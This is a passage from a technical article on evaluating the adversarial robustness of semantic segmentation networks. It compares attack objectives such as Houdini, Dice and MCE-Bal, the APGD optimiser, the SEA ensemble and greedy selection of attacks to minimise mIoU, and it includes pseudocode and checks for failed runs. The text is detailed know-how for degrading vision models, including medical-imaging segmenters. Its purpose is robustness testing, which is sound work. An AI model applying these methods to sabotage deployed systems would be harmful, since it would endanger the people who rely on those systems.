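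The order of the pixels is a more practical problem. The increments are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the errors, and pixels with large errors come first, when the increments are largest. In the example, pixels A and C are both road, but the misclassified pixel A has four times the weight of pixel C, which is still correct. Under soft Jaccard, both would have a weight of 0.155. This ordering makes sense in training, where the largest errors should be corrected first, but in an attack it shifts weight towards pixels that are already wrong, as cross-entropy does. The softmax factor $p(1-p)$ limits the effect by removing most of the weight of confidently wrong pixels.

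The effect can still be large for small classes. A pixel in a class of $N$ pixels has a weight of $1/(N+f)$, where $f$ is the number of pixels outside the class with larger errors. If a class has 100 pixels and 9,900 outside pixels have larger errors than one of them, that pixel's weight is 1/10,000, compared with 1/100 if it came first in the order. The confidently correct pixels of a rare class, which are the most important to flip in an attack on mIoU, can therefore lose most of their weight.

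Lovász-Softmax offers a guarantee that soft Jaccard lacks. With two classes, half of the cut-offs lie below 0.5, where the Jaccard loss is at most 1, and half lie above 0.5, where it is at most the actual Jaccard loss of the prediction. If the Lovász-Softmax loss for a class is $L$, its IoU is therefore at most $2(1-L)$, so raising $L$ to 0.9 guarantees an IoU of at most 20%. With more classes, a model can label a pixel correctly at a probability well below 0.5, so $L$ must be much closer to 1 to guarantee anything.

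### Houdini

Cisse and colleagues designed Houdini for attacks from the start. Let $g(x, y)$ be the score that a network gives to the true output $y$ for the image $x$, let $\hat{y}$ be the output with the highest score, and let $\ell(\hat{y}, y)$ be the task loss, such as one minus mIoU. The objective is

$$L_H = \mathbb{P}_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\right]\cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

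The first factor is the probability that a random number $\gamma$ from the standard normal distribution exceeds the true output's score minus the predicted output's score. This probability is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.84 when the wrong prediction leads by 1, and 0.98 when it leads by 2. The second factor is the measured score, with no smoothing.

The probability in Houdini cannot exceed 1, so Houdini is a lower bound on the task loss. A Houdini value of 0.8 therefore guarantees an mIoU of at most 20%. Robey and colleagues recommend this kind of bound for an attacker. The probability is also at least 0.5, because the predicted output has the highest score, so Houdini is never less than half the task loss. It approaches the full task loss as the wrong prediction's lead in score grows.

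The gradient has a simple form. With $m = g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y})$,

$$\frac{\partial L_H}{\partial g(x,y)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2}\,\ell(\hat{y},y), \qquad \frac{\partial L_H}{\partial g(x,\hat{y})} = +\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2}\,\ell(\hat{y},y)$$

The attack lowers the score of the true output and raises that of the predicted one, most strongly when the two scores are close. If the prediction is perfect, the task loss and the gradient are both zero. For untargeted attacks, Cisse and colleagues suggest using an alternative output, such as the one with the second-highest score.

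The gradient treats $\ell$ as a constant, so following it raises the probability factor from 0.5 towards 1 but doesn't indicate which label changes would increase the task loss. The guarantee therefore applies to the value of Houdini, not to the direction of the attack.

In segmentation, this removes most of the connection with mIoU. An image has a single mIoU, so $\ell$ multiplies the whole gradient by the same positive number. The sign function in PGD discards that number, as does dividing the gradient by its length, which Cisse and colleagues do in their attacks on human pose estimation. The remaining effect is a weighting by score margin.

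The form of this weighting depends on how the attacker defines the score of a whole label map, which Cisse and colleagues do not specify in their segmentation experiments. There are two natural choices:

- **One margin for the whole map.** If the score is the sum of the logits of the chosen labels, the pixels that the model gets right cancel out of the margin. The gradient then acts only on pixels that are already wrong, the opposite of masked cross-entropy. It is also likely to vanish. With 100 wrong pixels that each have a margin of −1, the exponential factor is $e^{-5000}$, which a computer rounds to zero.
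- **One margin per pixel.** If the attacker compares the true class with the strongest wrong class at each pixel, the weight follows a bell curve. It is 0.40 at a margin of zero, 0.054 at 2 and 0.0000015 at 5. Houdini then concentrates on pixels near the decision boundary and, like the other confidence weightings, ignores the size of the class.

An attacker could restore the connection with mIoU by multiplying each pixel's margin term by that pixel's value in the flip formula. This would be a new objective, and most of its advantage would come from the class weights.

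Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, an early segmentation network, on the Cityscapes validation images. They measured perceptibility as the root-mean-square change to the image, both at the point where mIoU had fallen by half and at the end of the attack, after convergence or 300 steps:

| Attack | Objective | Perceptibility at half the clean mIoU | Perceptibility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
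| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 0.0037 | 0.0117 |
| Untargeted | Houdini | 0.0026 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 0.0074 | 0.0389 |
| Targeted | Houdini | 0.0054 | 0.0392 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini halved mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller than cross-entropy required. This advantage had fallen to 19% by the end of the attack, and Houdini had no advantage in the targeted attack. The result was clearer for pose estimation, where Houdini's final untargeted perturbation was about half as large as the one produced with the training loss.

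This experiment compares the perturbation sizes needed to cause a fixed amount of damage, whereas a robustness evaluation compares the damage at a fixed radius. It also measures the average change to the image rather than the largest change to any colour value. We therefore can't tell from these results how far Houdini would lower mIoU at 8/255. Houdini was compared only with plain cross-entropy, and weighting by margin could have produced the same gain without using the measured score.

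### Tests of overlap losses as attacks

Most direct tests of overlap losses come from medical imaging. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaced cross-entropy with the soft Dice loss in attacks on a 3D network that outlines brain tumours in MRI scans. The data covered 283 patients, a fifth of whom were kept for testing. The paper's Dice formula has no term for the background class, but background voxels (3D pixels) predicted as tumour still count as false positives.

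The attack could change each value by up to 5% of the maximum intensity, or about 13/255. One FGSM step lowered the Dice coefficient of the tumour core from 0.821 to 0.561, and ten smaller steps lowered it to 0.342. For the enhancing part of the tumour, which takes up contrast agent, the coefficient fell from 0.668 to 0.370 after one step and 0.230 after ten. These results show that Dice works as an attack objective, but not whether it works better than cross-entropy, because Liu and colleagues did not run the same attack with cross-entropy.

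Wang and Xu (2024), in *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, did compare objectives, and the overlap loss came last. They attacked four networks that segment the stomach and bowels in MRI slices, using a single FGSM step with a radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255. They had trained all four on the sum of a Dice loss and a focal loss, which is a version of cross-entropy that reduces the weight of pixels the model already classifies well. The table gives the Dice coefficient before and after each attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack:

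| Network | No attack | Binary cross-entropy | Focal loss | Focal + Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net with VGG | 0.751 | 0.406 | 0.511 | 0.577 |
| U-Net with ResNeXt | 0.784 | 0.387 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| U-Net with EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| U-Net++ with EfficientNet | 0.802 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.471 |

Binary cross-entropy was the strongest objective on every network, and adding Dice to the focal loss weakened the attack every time. For a single mask, Dice coefficients of 0.802 and 0.375 correspond to IoUs of 0.67 and 0.23, but the conversion is only approximate for averages.

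This is evidence that an objective resembling the score does not necessarily lower it the most. But it has limited bearing on attacks with hundreds of steps, because the main weakness of cross-entropy develops as misclassified pixels accumulate and dominate the gradient. A single-step attack takes its gradient from the clean image, where most pixels are still classified correctly. Wang and Xu also did not test Dice alone, and the networks had been trained to minimize the combined loss, which may have made its gradient on clean images less informative.

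*DARD* (2025) also uses the Dice loss, combining it with PGD and with weights that shift from correctly classified to misclassified samples, as in SegPGD. However, the attack targets classifiers of small photographs, not segmentation models.

No published test appears to compare soft Jaccard, Dice, Lovász-Softmax or Houdini with MCE-Bal. Croce and colleagues compared five single attacks, including MCE-Bal, but none used an overlap loss. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five other objectives, and *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* compared EroSeg with PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, but neither comparison included an overlap loss or MCE-Bal.

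Matyasko and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for soft Jaccard. They ran their attack with six fixed values of $q$ on three robust models, at three radii each. The attack with $q = 0$, which has the confidence profile of soft Jaccard but no class weights, gave the lowest mIoU of the six in four of the nine settings and equalled or beat cross-entropy in all nine. The largest gap was on PASCAL VOC at 12/255, where the mIoU was 12.1% with $q = 0$ and 22.9% with cross-entropy.

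Class weights seem to add to this. On a robust ADE20K model at 8/255, the attack with $q = 0$ left an mIoU of 8.0%, while MCE-Bal left 5.6% on the same type of model in the tests by Croce and colleagues. The two objectives also treat misclassified pixels differently, so the class weights may not explain the whole gap. Soft Jaccard combines this confidence profile with class weights and also accounts for false positives, so it is a promising candidate to compare directly with MCE-Bal.

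### Query-based attacks that read mIoU directly

An attack that doesn't use gradients doesn't need a smooth objective. Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, search with only the model's predicted labels. In a preliminary test, they added small random changes to an image and kept each one only if it lowered a chosen score. The search worked better when that score was the image's mIoU than when it was pixel accuracy. Their full method, Discrete Linear Attack, uses the first fifth of its queries to try patterns of horizontal or vertical lines, in which every value changes by the full radius. It then reverses the sign of the best pattern in smaller and smaller blocks and keeps the reversals that lower mIoU. At a radius of 8/255 on Cityscapes, 50 queries reduced the mIoU of a PSPNet from 77.83% to 2.14% and that of SegFormer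 from 80.43% to 18.12%. *SegPAR* avoids mIoU partly because mIoU is not smooth, but these results suggest that this is not a serious obstacle for a search that only has to compare two scores. Like *SegPAR*'s reward, mIoU measured against the clean prediction needs no ground truth.

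## Running the attack and taking the worst case over several

Even an attack with a well-chosen objective fails if the optimiser stops early or gets stuck. Croce and colleagues run APGD three times on each image, using a different objective each time and shrinking the radius in stages. They then choose one of the three results for each image to minimise mIoU over the whole dataset.

### How APGD sets its step

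PGD needs a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The CosPGD paper suggested 0.03, or about 7.7/255, but Croce and colleagues found that 0.01 gave a stronger attack. For their final comparison, they searched a small grid at two radii and extrapolated to the rest, which gave 0.005 at a radius of 8/255 and 0.006 at 12/255.

APGD sets the step size itself, so the user only has to choose the number of steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed it for image classifiers. It works as follows:

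1. Start with a step size of twice the radius, so that a single step can carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.
2. At each step, compute the ordinary PGD update and combine it with the previous move.
3. Keep a copy of the image with the highest objective so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best value has not improved since.
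5. After halving, go back to the saved image and continue from there.

If $z^{(t+1)}$ is the image after an ordinary PGD step, the combined update is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + 0.75\,(z^{(t+1)} - x^{(t)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(t)} - x^{(t-1)})\right)$$

Suppose a colour value rose by 4 in the previous step and the new gradient would lower it by 2. Adding three quarters of the new change to one quarter of the previous one gives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the value falls by only 0.5. This damping helps most in the early steps, which are large and can easily overshoot.

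In a run of 300 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 66, 123, 171, 210, 240, 261, 279 and 297. At the first checkpoint, APGD halves the step size unless at least 50 of the 66 steps raised the objective. The long first interval lets the attack explore widely before it refines its best result. Because the checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, a 300-step run stopped at step 100 differs from a run planned for 100 steps. Croce and Hein found that with more planned steps, the objective rises more slowly but ends up higher.

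On 43 robust classifiers, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD variants in 32 cases. The benefit for segmentation is less consistent. In the first version of their paper, Croce and colleagues replaced PGD with APGD in SegPGD and attacked an adversarially trained PASCAL VOC model with 100 steps. At 12/255, pixel accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.3%, while mIoU hardly changed (15.0% and 14.9%). At 8/255, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.2%, but mIoU rose from 39.4% to 41.3%. SegPGD's objective ignores class, so optimising it better does not necessarily lower mIoU.

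Halmosi and colleagues use a different optimiser, Projected Adam, in two of their ten attacks. Adam scales the step for each colour value according to the size of its recent gradients. They run it for 200 steps with a step size of 2/255 and project the image after each one.

### What to monitor and which image to keep

With a masked objective, the value that APGD monitors drops whenever a pixel flips. Suppose one step flips 100 borderline pixels and raises the cross-entropy of 900 other correct pixels by 0.05 each. The masked loss falls by about 69 from the flipped pixels and rises by 45 from the others, so APGD would count the step as a failure even though it added errors. After enough such steps, APGD would halve the step size and return to an earlier image with fewer misclassified pixels.

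With the mask applied only to the gradient, the monitored value rises by at least 45 in this example. For MCE-Bal, the same rule means monitoring cross-entropy with the class weights but without the mask.

The image with the highest monitored loss is not always the most damaging one. For example, 700 misclassified pixels that each have a true-class probability of 0.01 contribute about 3,220 to the loss, while 1,000 misclassified pixels with a probability of 0.1 contribute only about 2,300. APGD would keep the first image, even though it has 300 fewer errors.

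An evaluator can avoid this by using the loss to set the step size but the score to choose which image to keep. For dataset mIoU, a suitable score is the sum of the class weights $1/N_y$ over the pixels that are still classified correctly. The forward pass at each step already provides the predicted labels, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Every attack in a comparison should use the same rule, since it could strengthen any of them.

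Keeping only the last image is riskier. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD implementations in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) could each return a final image that the model classified correctly even though an earlier one had fooled it. This fault is harder to notice in segmentation because the model usually still misclassifies many pixels in the last image.

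### Shrinking the radius in stages

Croce and colleagues found that different objectives worked best on different images, and the worst case over all of them was well below the result of any single one. This suggested that each run was getting stuck. But accuracy kept falling as they enlarged the radius, so the gradients were still useful. They therefore adapted a method from an earlier attack on classifiers that searches a larger region first and then narrows it.

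They split the 300 steps in the ratio 3:3:4. For a target radius of 8/255, the stages are:

| Stage | Steps | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 16/255 |
| 2 | 90 | 12/255 |
| 3 | 120 | 8/255 |

Between stages, the attacker projects the best image so far onto the next radius. A colour value that started at 100 and reached 115 in the first stage moves back to 112. If it is still at 112 after the second stage, it moves back to 108. A value of 105 stays unchanged. The projection may undo some of the damage, but the projected image is still a better starting point than the clean image or random noise. Only images from the last stage count as results, because earlier ones can exceed the permitted radius.

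Croce and colleagues compared shrinking the radius with two alternatives that also use 300 steps: one run at a constant radius, and three runs of 100 steps from different random starts. They attacked an adversarially trained UPerNet, a common segmentation network, on PASCAL VOC. Shrinking the radius gave the lowest pixel accuracy in almost every case, with the largest gains at 12/255. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*, the supplement to the published paper, reports the same comparison for mIoU. Shrinking the radius gave the lowest mIoU at both 8/255 and 12/255, with each of the three objectives and with the objectives combined.

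In the first version of the paper, masked cross-entropy at 12/255 reduced pixel accuracy to 38.8% with 100 steps at a constant radius, and to 31.6% with 300 steps and a shrinking radius. At 8/255 the figures were 74.6% and 73.7%, and at 4/255 there was no gain. Some of these differences come from the extra 200 steps.

### Number of steps and random seeds

Croce and colleagues ran the full ensemble with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps per objective. Pixel accuracy and mIoU fell substantially between 50 and 300 steps but only by about 0.1 points each between 300 and 500, so the group chose 300. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues kept the 300 steps, along with APGD, a single random start and the shrinking radius.

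Each run starts from a random point, so its result depends on the random seed. The supplement gives the mean mIoU and standard deviation over three seeds for the robust UPerNet on PASCAL VOC:

| Radius | MCE | MCE-Bal | Jensen-Shannon | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.2 | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 64.9 ± 0.4 |
| 8/255 | 40.8 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 0.2 | 41.3 ± 0.0 | 34.6 ± 0.1 |
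| 12/255 | 10.2 ± 0.2 | 6.6 ± 0.1 | 15.0 ± 0.1 | 5.5 ± 0.3 |

The spread across seeds is small, but at 12/255 it is larger than the 0.1-point gain from 500 steps. It also understates how much individual images vary, because high and low results partly cancel over 1,449 images. Seeds may not be the only source of variation, since elsewhere in the supplement Croce and colleagues give an mIoU of 67.4% for MCE-Bal at 4/255 on the same type of model, 1.6 points below the mean in the table.

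### The three runs in SEA

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) makes three 300-step runs, one each with MCE, MCE-Bal and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That takes 900 gradient computations per image, or about 1.3 million for the PASCAL VOC validation set. The first version had four runs, with SegPGD's loss and a masked spherical loss instead of MCE-Bal. The masked spherical loss lowers the true-class logit after scaling each pixel's logits to unit length. Evaluators should state which version they used, because the first has no class-weighted objective.

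Dropping one of the three runs changes the result only slightly. The supplement reports the following mIoUs for each pair:

| Runs | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE + MCE-Bal | 65.1 | 35.1 | 5.6 |
| MCE + Jensen-Shannon | 64.9 | 35.2 | 6.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon + MCE-Bal | 64.9 | 34.7 | 5.6 |
| All three | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |

Running only Jensen-Shannon and MCE-Bal gives an mIoU within 0.1 points of the full ensemble's, using two thirds of the compute. Adding MCE makes more difference to pixel accuracy, which at 12/255 is 28.1% under the full ensemble and 32.6% under that pair. These results come from one model, so they are weak grounds for dropping MCE when testing a new defence.

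Combining runs can also help when the objectives are closely related. Matyasko and colleagues used SEA's method to combine runs of their attack with different fixed values of $q$. The combination gave a lower mIoU than the best single run in all nine settings. On PASCAL VOC at 8/255, mIoU fell from 40.0% to 36.3%. The combination used several times as many gradient steps, so some of the gain may come from the extra steps.

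### Why the worst attack per image is not enough

An evaluator now has three attacked versions of each image and has to choose one. If all images have the same number of scored pixels, choosing the version with the lowest pixel accuracy for each image also gives the lowest average accuracy. The same method works for image-wise mIoU, but it can fail for dataset mIoU.

Take one class in a test set of two images. The first image contains 10 pixels of the class, and two attacks have produced different results on it:

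| Attack on image 1 | True positives | False positives | IoU in image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1/10 = 10.0% |
| b | 10 | 80 | 10/90 = 11.1% |

Attack a gives the lower IoU, so choosing the worst result per image selects it. The second image contains 50 pixels of the class, and the model labels them all correctly, with no false positives. The pooled IoU is then:

| Attack on image 1 | Pooled true positives | Pooled union | Pooled IoU |
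|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 50 = 51 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 85.0% |
| b | 10 + 50 = 60 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 42.9% |

The per-image choice leaves a pooled IoU almost twice as high as the alternative does. Attack a nearly erases the class from the first image, but that image contains only 10 of the class's 60 pixels. Attack b doesn't change the predictions on those pixels but adds 80 false positives, which more than double the pooled union.

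Selecting by pixel accuracy would give attack b here because it causes more errors, but pixel accuracy doesn't account for class, so this rule can give the wrong attack on other images.

For each image, Halmosi and colleagues choose whichever of their ten attacks gives the lowest value of the score they are reporting, either pixel accuracy or mIoU. Choosing by mIoU gives the lowest image-wise mIoU these attacks can achieve, but a different choice of attacks across the images might give a lower dataset mIoU.

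### The greedy search

With three attacks on 1,449 images, there are $3^{1449}$ combinations, or about $10^{691}$, so an evaluator can't try them all. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search, which makes one improvement at a time. A simple version has four steps:

1. For every attack and image, store the true positives, false positives and false negatives of each class.
2. Start with the attack that has the lowest dataset mIoU on its own, and use its result for every image.
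3. Go through the images. For each one, replace its counts with those of another attack and recompute dataset mIoU. Keep the change if mIoU falls.
4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass changes nothing.

In the two-image example, a search that starts with attack a would switch the first image to attack b and lower the pooled IoU from 85.0% to 42.9%. For PASCAL VOC with 21 classes, the stored counts total about 274,000 numbers, so the search takes very little time compared with the attacks. The final mIoU cannot exceed that of the best single attack, because the search starts there and only accepts changes that lower it. The clean image can be a fourth candidate, since an attack sometimes corrects a mistake by the model.

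For a single class, this search always finds the best combination. Let $r$ be the current pooled IoU. Replacing one image's result lowers the IoU exactly when

$$\Delta TP < r\,\Delta U$$

where $\Delta TP$ and $\Delta U$ are the changes in the pooled true positives and union. If no single replacement satisfies this inequality, adding up the changes from several replacements can't satisfy it either.

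With more than one class the search can get stuck. Suppose two images each contain 40 pedestrian and 60 road pixels. One attack makes the model label everything as road, and another makes it label everything as pedestrian:

| Image 1 | Image 2 | Pedestrian IoU | Road IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All road | All road | 0/80 = 0.0% | 120/200 = 60.0% | 30.0% |
| All road | All pedestrian | 40/140 = 28.6% | 60/160 = 37.5% | 33.0% |
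| All pedestrian | All pedestrian | 80/200 = 40.0% | 0/120 = 0.0% | 20.0% |

A search that starts with both images labelled road stops there because switching either one alone raises mIoU to 33.0%, although switching both would lower it to 20.0%. Starting from the best single attack avoids the problem here but not in general. The search takes little compute, so an evaluator can repeat it from each attack and with the images in different orders, then keep the lowest mIoU.

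Comparing the two versions of SEA gives a rough estimate of what the search adds. The first version chose the result with the lowest pixel accuracy for each image. With four attacks, it reduced the robust UPerNet's mIoU to 63.8% at 4/255, 37.0% at 8/255 and 8.1% at 12/255. In the published version, MCE and Jensen-Shannon alone, both among those four attacks, reduced it to 64.9%, 35.2% and 6.0%. The newer figures are about two points lower at the two larger radii but 1.1 points higher at 4/255. Other details must therefore differ between the versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

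### The whole evaluation in pseudocode

The following pseudocode puts the steps together, with `eps` as the target radius:

```
attacks = [MCE, MCE_Bal, JS]

for attack in attacks:
    for image, labels in test_set:
        x = image + random noise of at most 2*eps
        for r, steps in [(2*eps, 90), (1.5*eps, 90), (eps, 120)]:
            x = project(x, image, r)       # also keeps values in [0, 1]
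            x = APGD(x, image, labels, attack, r, steps)   # best image
        counts[attack][image] = TP, FP, FN per class for model(x)

best = the attack with the lowest dataset mIoU
choice[image] = best, for every image

repeat:
    for image in test_set:
        for attack in attacks:
            if using attack for this image lowers dataset mIoU:
                choice[image] = attack
until a full pass changes nothing

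report the dataset mIoU of choice
```

For image-wise mIoU, the evaluator weights MCE-Bal by the pixel counts of each image and skips the greedy search.

If the threat model involves ordinary image files, the evaluator should round the colour values to whole numbers out of 255 before computing the counts. Rounding can weaken an attack, and at a radius of 0.25/255 it removes the perturbation entirely.

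### Signs of a failed run

If mIoU stops falling early, the attack may have converged or the optimiser may be stuck. Plotting the objective and mIoU together can help identify the cause. If the objective keeps rising while mIoU stays flat, the attack is probably increasing the loss on pixels that are already misclassified, and a different objective may help. If both are flat, the problem may be the step size or the gradients.

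Pintor and colleagues test for convergence by tracking the best loss found so far. They flag a run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, since more steps would probably help. This test is less informative for APGD because its steps may be tiny by the end, which flattens the loss curve whether or not a better solution exists. Rerunning a few dozen images with twice as many steps is a better check, because APGD then also explores for longer at the start.

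Oscillating pixels are easy to miss in the overall score. If one step makes 5,000 pixels wrong and 4,800 others right again, the number of errors rises by only 200. The evaluator can count the changes in each direction at every step. If both counts stay large and nearly equal, a smaller step size, the Jensen-Shannon objective, or a mask with a confidence threshold may help.

A larger radius should never give a higher mIoU. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so if the measured mIoU is higher at 12/255, the attack at 12/255 has failed. The evaluator can start a new run from the 8/255 result or include that result in the greedy search.

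A very large radius provides a stricter test. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey image, so a deterministic model predicts the same label map for all of them. A single map with the most frequent label at each position scores only about 10% mIoU on Cityscapes, so an attack that leaves 40% at this radius has clearly failed. Pintor and colleagues use a similar check for classifiers, running the attack with no limit on the perturbation and looking for inputs on which it still fails.

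Some defences hide the gradients that an attack needs, for example by adding a step with no useful derivative or by making the model's output random. A first check is whether computing the gradient with respect to the image gives zero or an error. Very large logits can also make the gradient zero, even without a deliberate defence. Croce and Hein describe a classifier whose gradient was zero for almost every colour value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again without changing any predicted label. With a single rival class, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the true-class logit rounds to zero once that logit leads by about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic.

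Gradients can also be too noisy to follow. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss at 100 random points very close to the image and flag the model if these losses differ from the original loss by at least 10% on average. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over several random draws. For a step without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can run the real step forwards and treat it as the identity when computing the gradient. An attacker who leaves the step out is attacking a different model, and the resulting images may not fool the real one.

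Attacks that don't use the target model's gradients provide an independent check. If perturbations computed on another network, or found by a query-based search, lower mIoU further than SEA does, the model's gradients are probably hidden. Croce and colleagues ran the test with other networks on a robust Segmenter model for ADE20K, which had a clean mIoU of 28.7%. At 8/255, perturbations from a normally trained model lowered mIoU only to 28.0%, and perturbations from a less robust adversarially trained model lowered it to 23.8%. SEA lowered it to 5.4%, so this test gave no sign of hidden gradients. SEA contains no black-box attack, and Croce and colleagues recommend adding one.

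Pintor and colleagues advise checking for zero and noisy gradients on a small sample before the main run, since either fault would make the full computation useless. After the run, the evaluator checks whether the attack converged and whether it chose the wrong final image, and needs to repeat it only on the affected images. They leave the unlimited attack until last, for when the other checks find no fault but the attack still fails.

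## How much lower the targeted attacks push mean IoU

Most of the evidence on how far a better objective lowers mIoU comes from two papers. Croce and colleagues compared MCE-Bal with four objectives that ignore class, and Matyasko and colleagues later compared TsallisPGD with five such objectives. Adding class weights to an otherwise identical attack lowers mIoU by up to 4.1 points. Some published attacks differ by nearly 20 points, but most of that difference appears to come from a better optimiser.

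### MCE-Bal against four other objectives

Croce and colleagues attacked six models at three radii each, which makes 18 settings. Every attack had 300 steps per image. They measured pixel accuracy and dataset mIoU on the full validation sets and counted the background as a class. The table gives the mIoU (%) that each attack left on four of the models, where "robust" means adversarially trained:

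| Model | Radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | Jensen-Shannon | MCE | MCE-Bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC UPerNet, normally trained | 0.25/255 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 41.9 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| | 0.5/255 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| | 1/255 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| VOC UPerNet, robust | 4/255 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| | 8/255 | 47.3 | 41.4 | 41.3 | 40.6 | 38.4 |
| | 12/255 | 26.4 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
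| ADE20K UPerNet, robust | 4/255 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| | 8/255 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| | 12/255 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ADE20K Segmenter, robust | 4/255 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| | 8/255 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| | 12/255 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

MCE-Bal gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18 settings, counting two ties. The comparison with MCE is the most informative because the two attacks use the same optimiser, mask and number of steps, and differ only in the class weights. The weights lowered mIoU in 13 settings, made no difference in two and raised it in three. On average they lowered it by about one point, but in several settings MCE had already brought it close to zero. On the robust VOC model at 12/255 and the Segmenter at 8/255, mIoU was about a third lower with the weights than with MCE. The largest drop in points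 came outside the 18 settings, on a larger robust UPerNet for VOC at 8/255, where mIoU was 41.0% under MCE and 36.9% under MCE-Bal.

The lower mIoU usually comes with higher pixel accuracy. On the robust VOC model at 8/255, MCE-Bal left an mIoU 2.2 points lower than MCE did (38.4% against 40.6%) but an accuracy 3.4 points higher (77.4% against 74.0%), which is about 7,600 more correctly labelled pixels per 473 × 473 image. MCE-Bal left a higher accuracy than MCE in 17 of the 18 settings, and both left 0.0% in the other.

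Two attacks can also cause almost the same number of errors but lower mIoU by very different amounts. On the same model and at the same radius, CosPGD left accuracy at 77.8%, 0.4 points higher than MCE-Bal did, but it left mIoU 8.9 points higher. At 12/255, the Jensen-Shannon attack left 38.6% accuracy and 15.1% mIoU, compared with 36.9% and 6.7% for MCE-Bal. An evaluator who ranks attacks by pixel accuracy can therefore discard the one that lowers mIoU most.

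### Why MCE-Bal falls behind at small radii

In three settings, another attack lowered mIoU more than MCE-Bal did. One was a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT, an early adversarial training method, where attacks at 2/255 left 0.3% mIoU with MCE and 1.0% with MCE-Bal. This difference has little practical meaning because even CosPGD, the weakest of the five attacks, left only 3.9%. The other two settings were VOC models at their smallest radius. On the robust UPerNet at 4/255, MCE-Bal was the weakest of the five attacks, leaving 67.4% mIoU compared with 64.8% for SegPGD.

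The result at 4/255 recurred on two of the three other robust models that Croce and colleagues tested. On these two, a PSPNet and a larger UPerNet for VOC, MCE-Bal was the weakest of their three objectives at 4/255 and the strongest at 8/255 and 12/255. On the third, a larger UPerNet for ADE20K, it was the strongest at every radius.

Masking may let flipped pixels revert at small radii, which could explain why MCE trailed the Jensen-Shannon attack by a point on the robust VOC model. But MCE-Bal uses the same mask and was another 1.5 points worse, so its class weights must also have weakened the attack.

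A likely reason is that MCE-Bal does not account for false positives, which matter most while mIoU is still high. By the formula for a single flip, the effect of a false positive on a class's IoU equals the effect of a false negative multiplied by that IoU. Labelling a background pixel as dog therefore does about 65% as much damage as missing a dog pixel when the IoU for dogs is 65%, but only about 7% as much once it has fallen to 7%. MCE-Bal gives a background pixel in VOC roughly 1/57 of the weight of a pixel from an average object class, so it underweights such a flip by a factor of nearly 40 in the first case and about four in the second.

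The results fit this explanation. The robust ADE20K models start with an mIoU of about 30%, and at 4/255 every attack leaves them at or below about 20%, so false positives lower mIoU relatively little. The VOC models at their smallest radii still have an mIoU of roughly 40% to 70%. Nobody appears to have tested the explanation, for example by counting false positives under each attack.

Results for EroSeg also support giving object classes more weight. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, an attack on VOC foreground pixels alone was stronger than an attack on all pixels. But when the experimenters varied the foreground weight from 0.4 to 0.9, with the background receiving the rest, 0.7 worked best, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, and 9 to 1 was too high. EroSeg runs for far fewer steps than MCE-Bal and differs from it in other ways, so the best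 ratio for MCE-Bal may be different. Still, weights milder than $1/N_y$, such as $1/\sqrt{N_y}$, would be worth trying at small radii.

### What the ensemble adds

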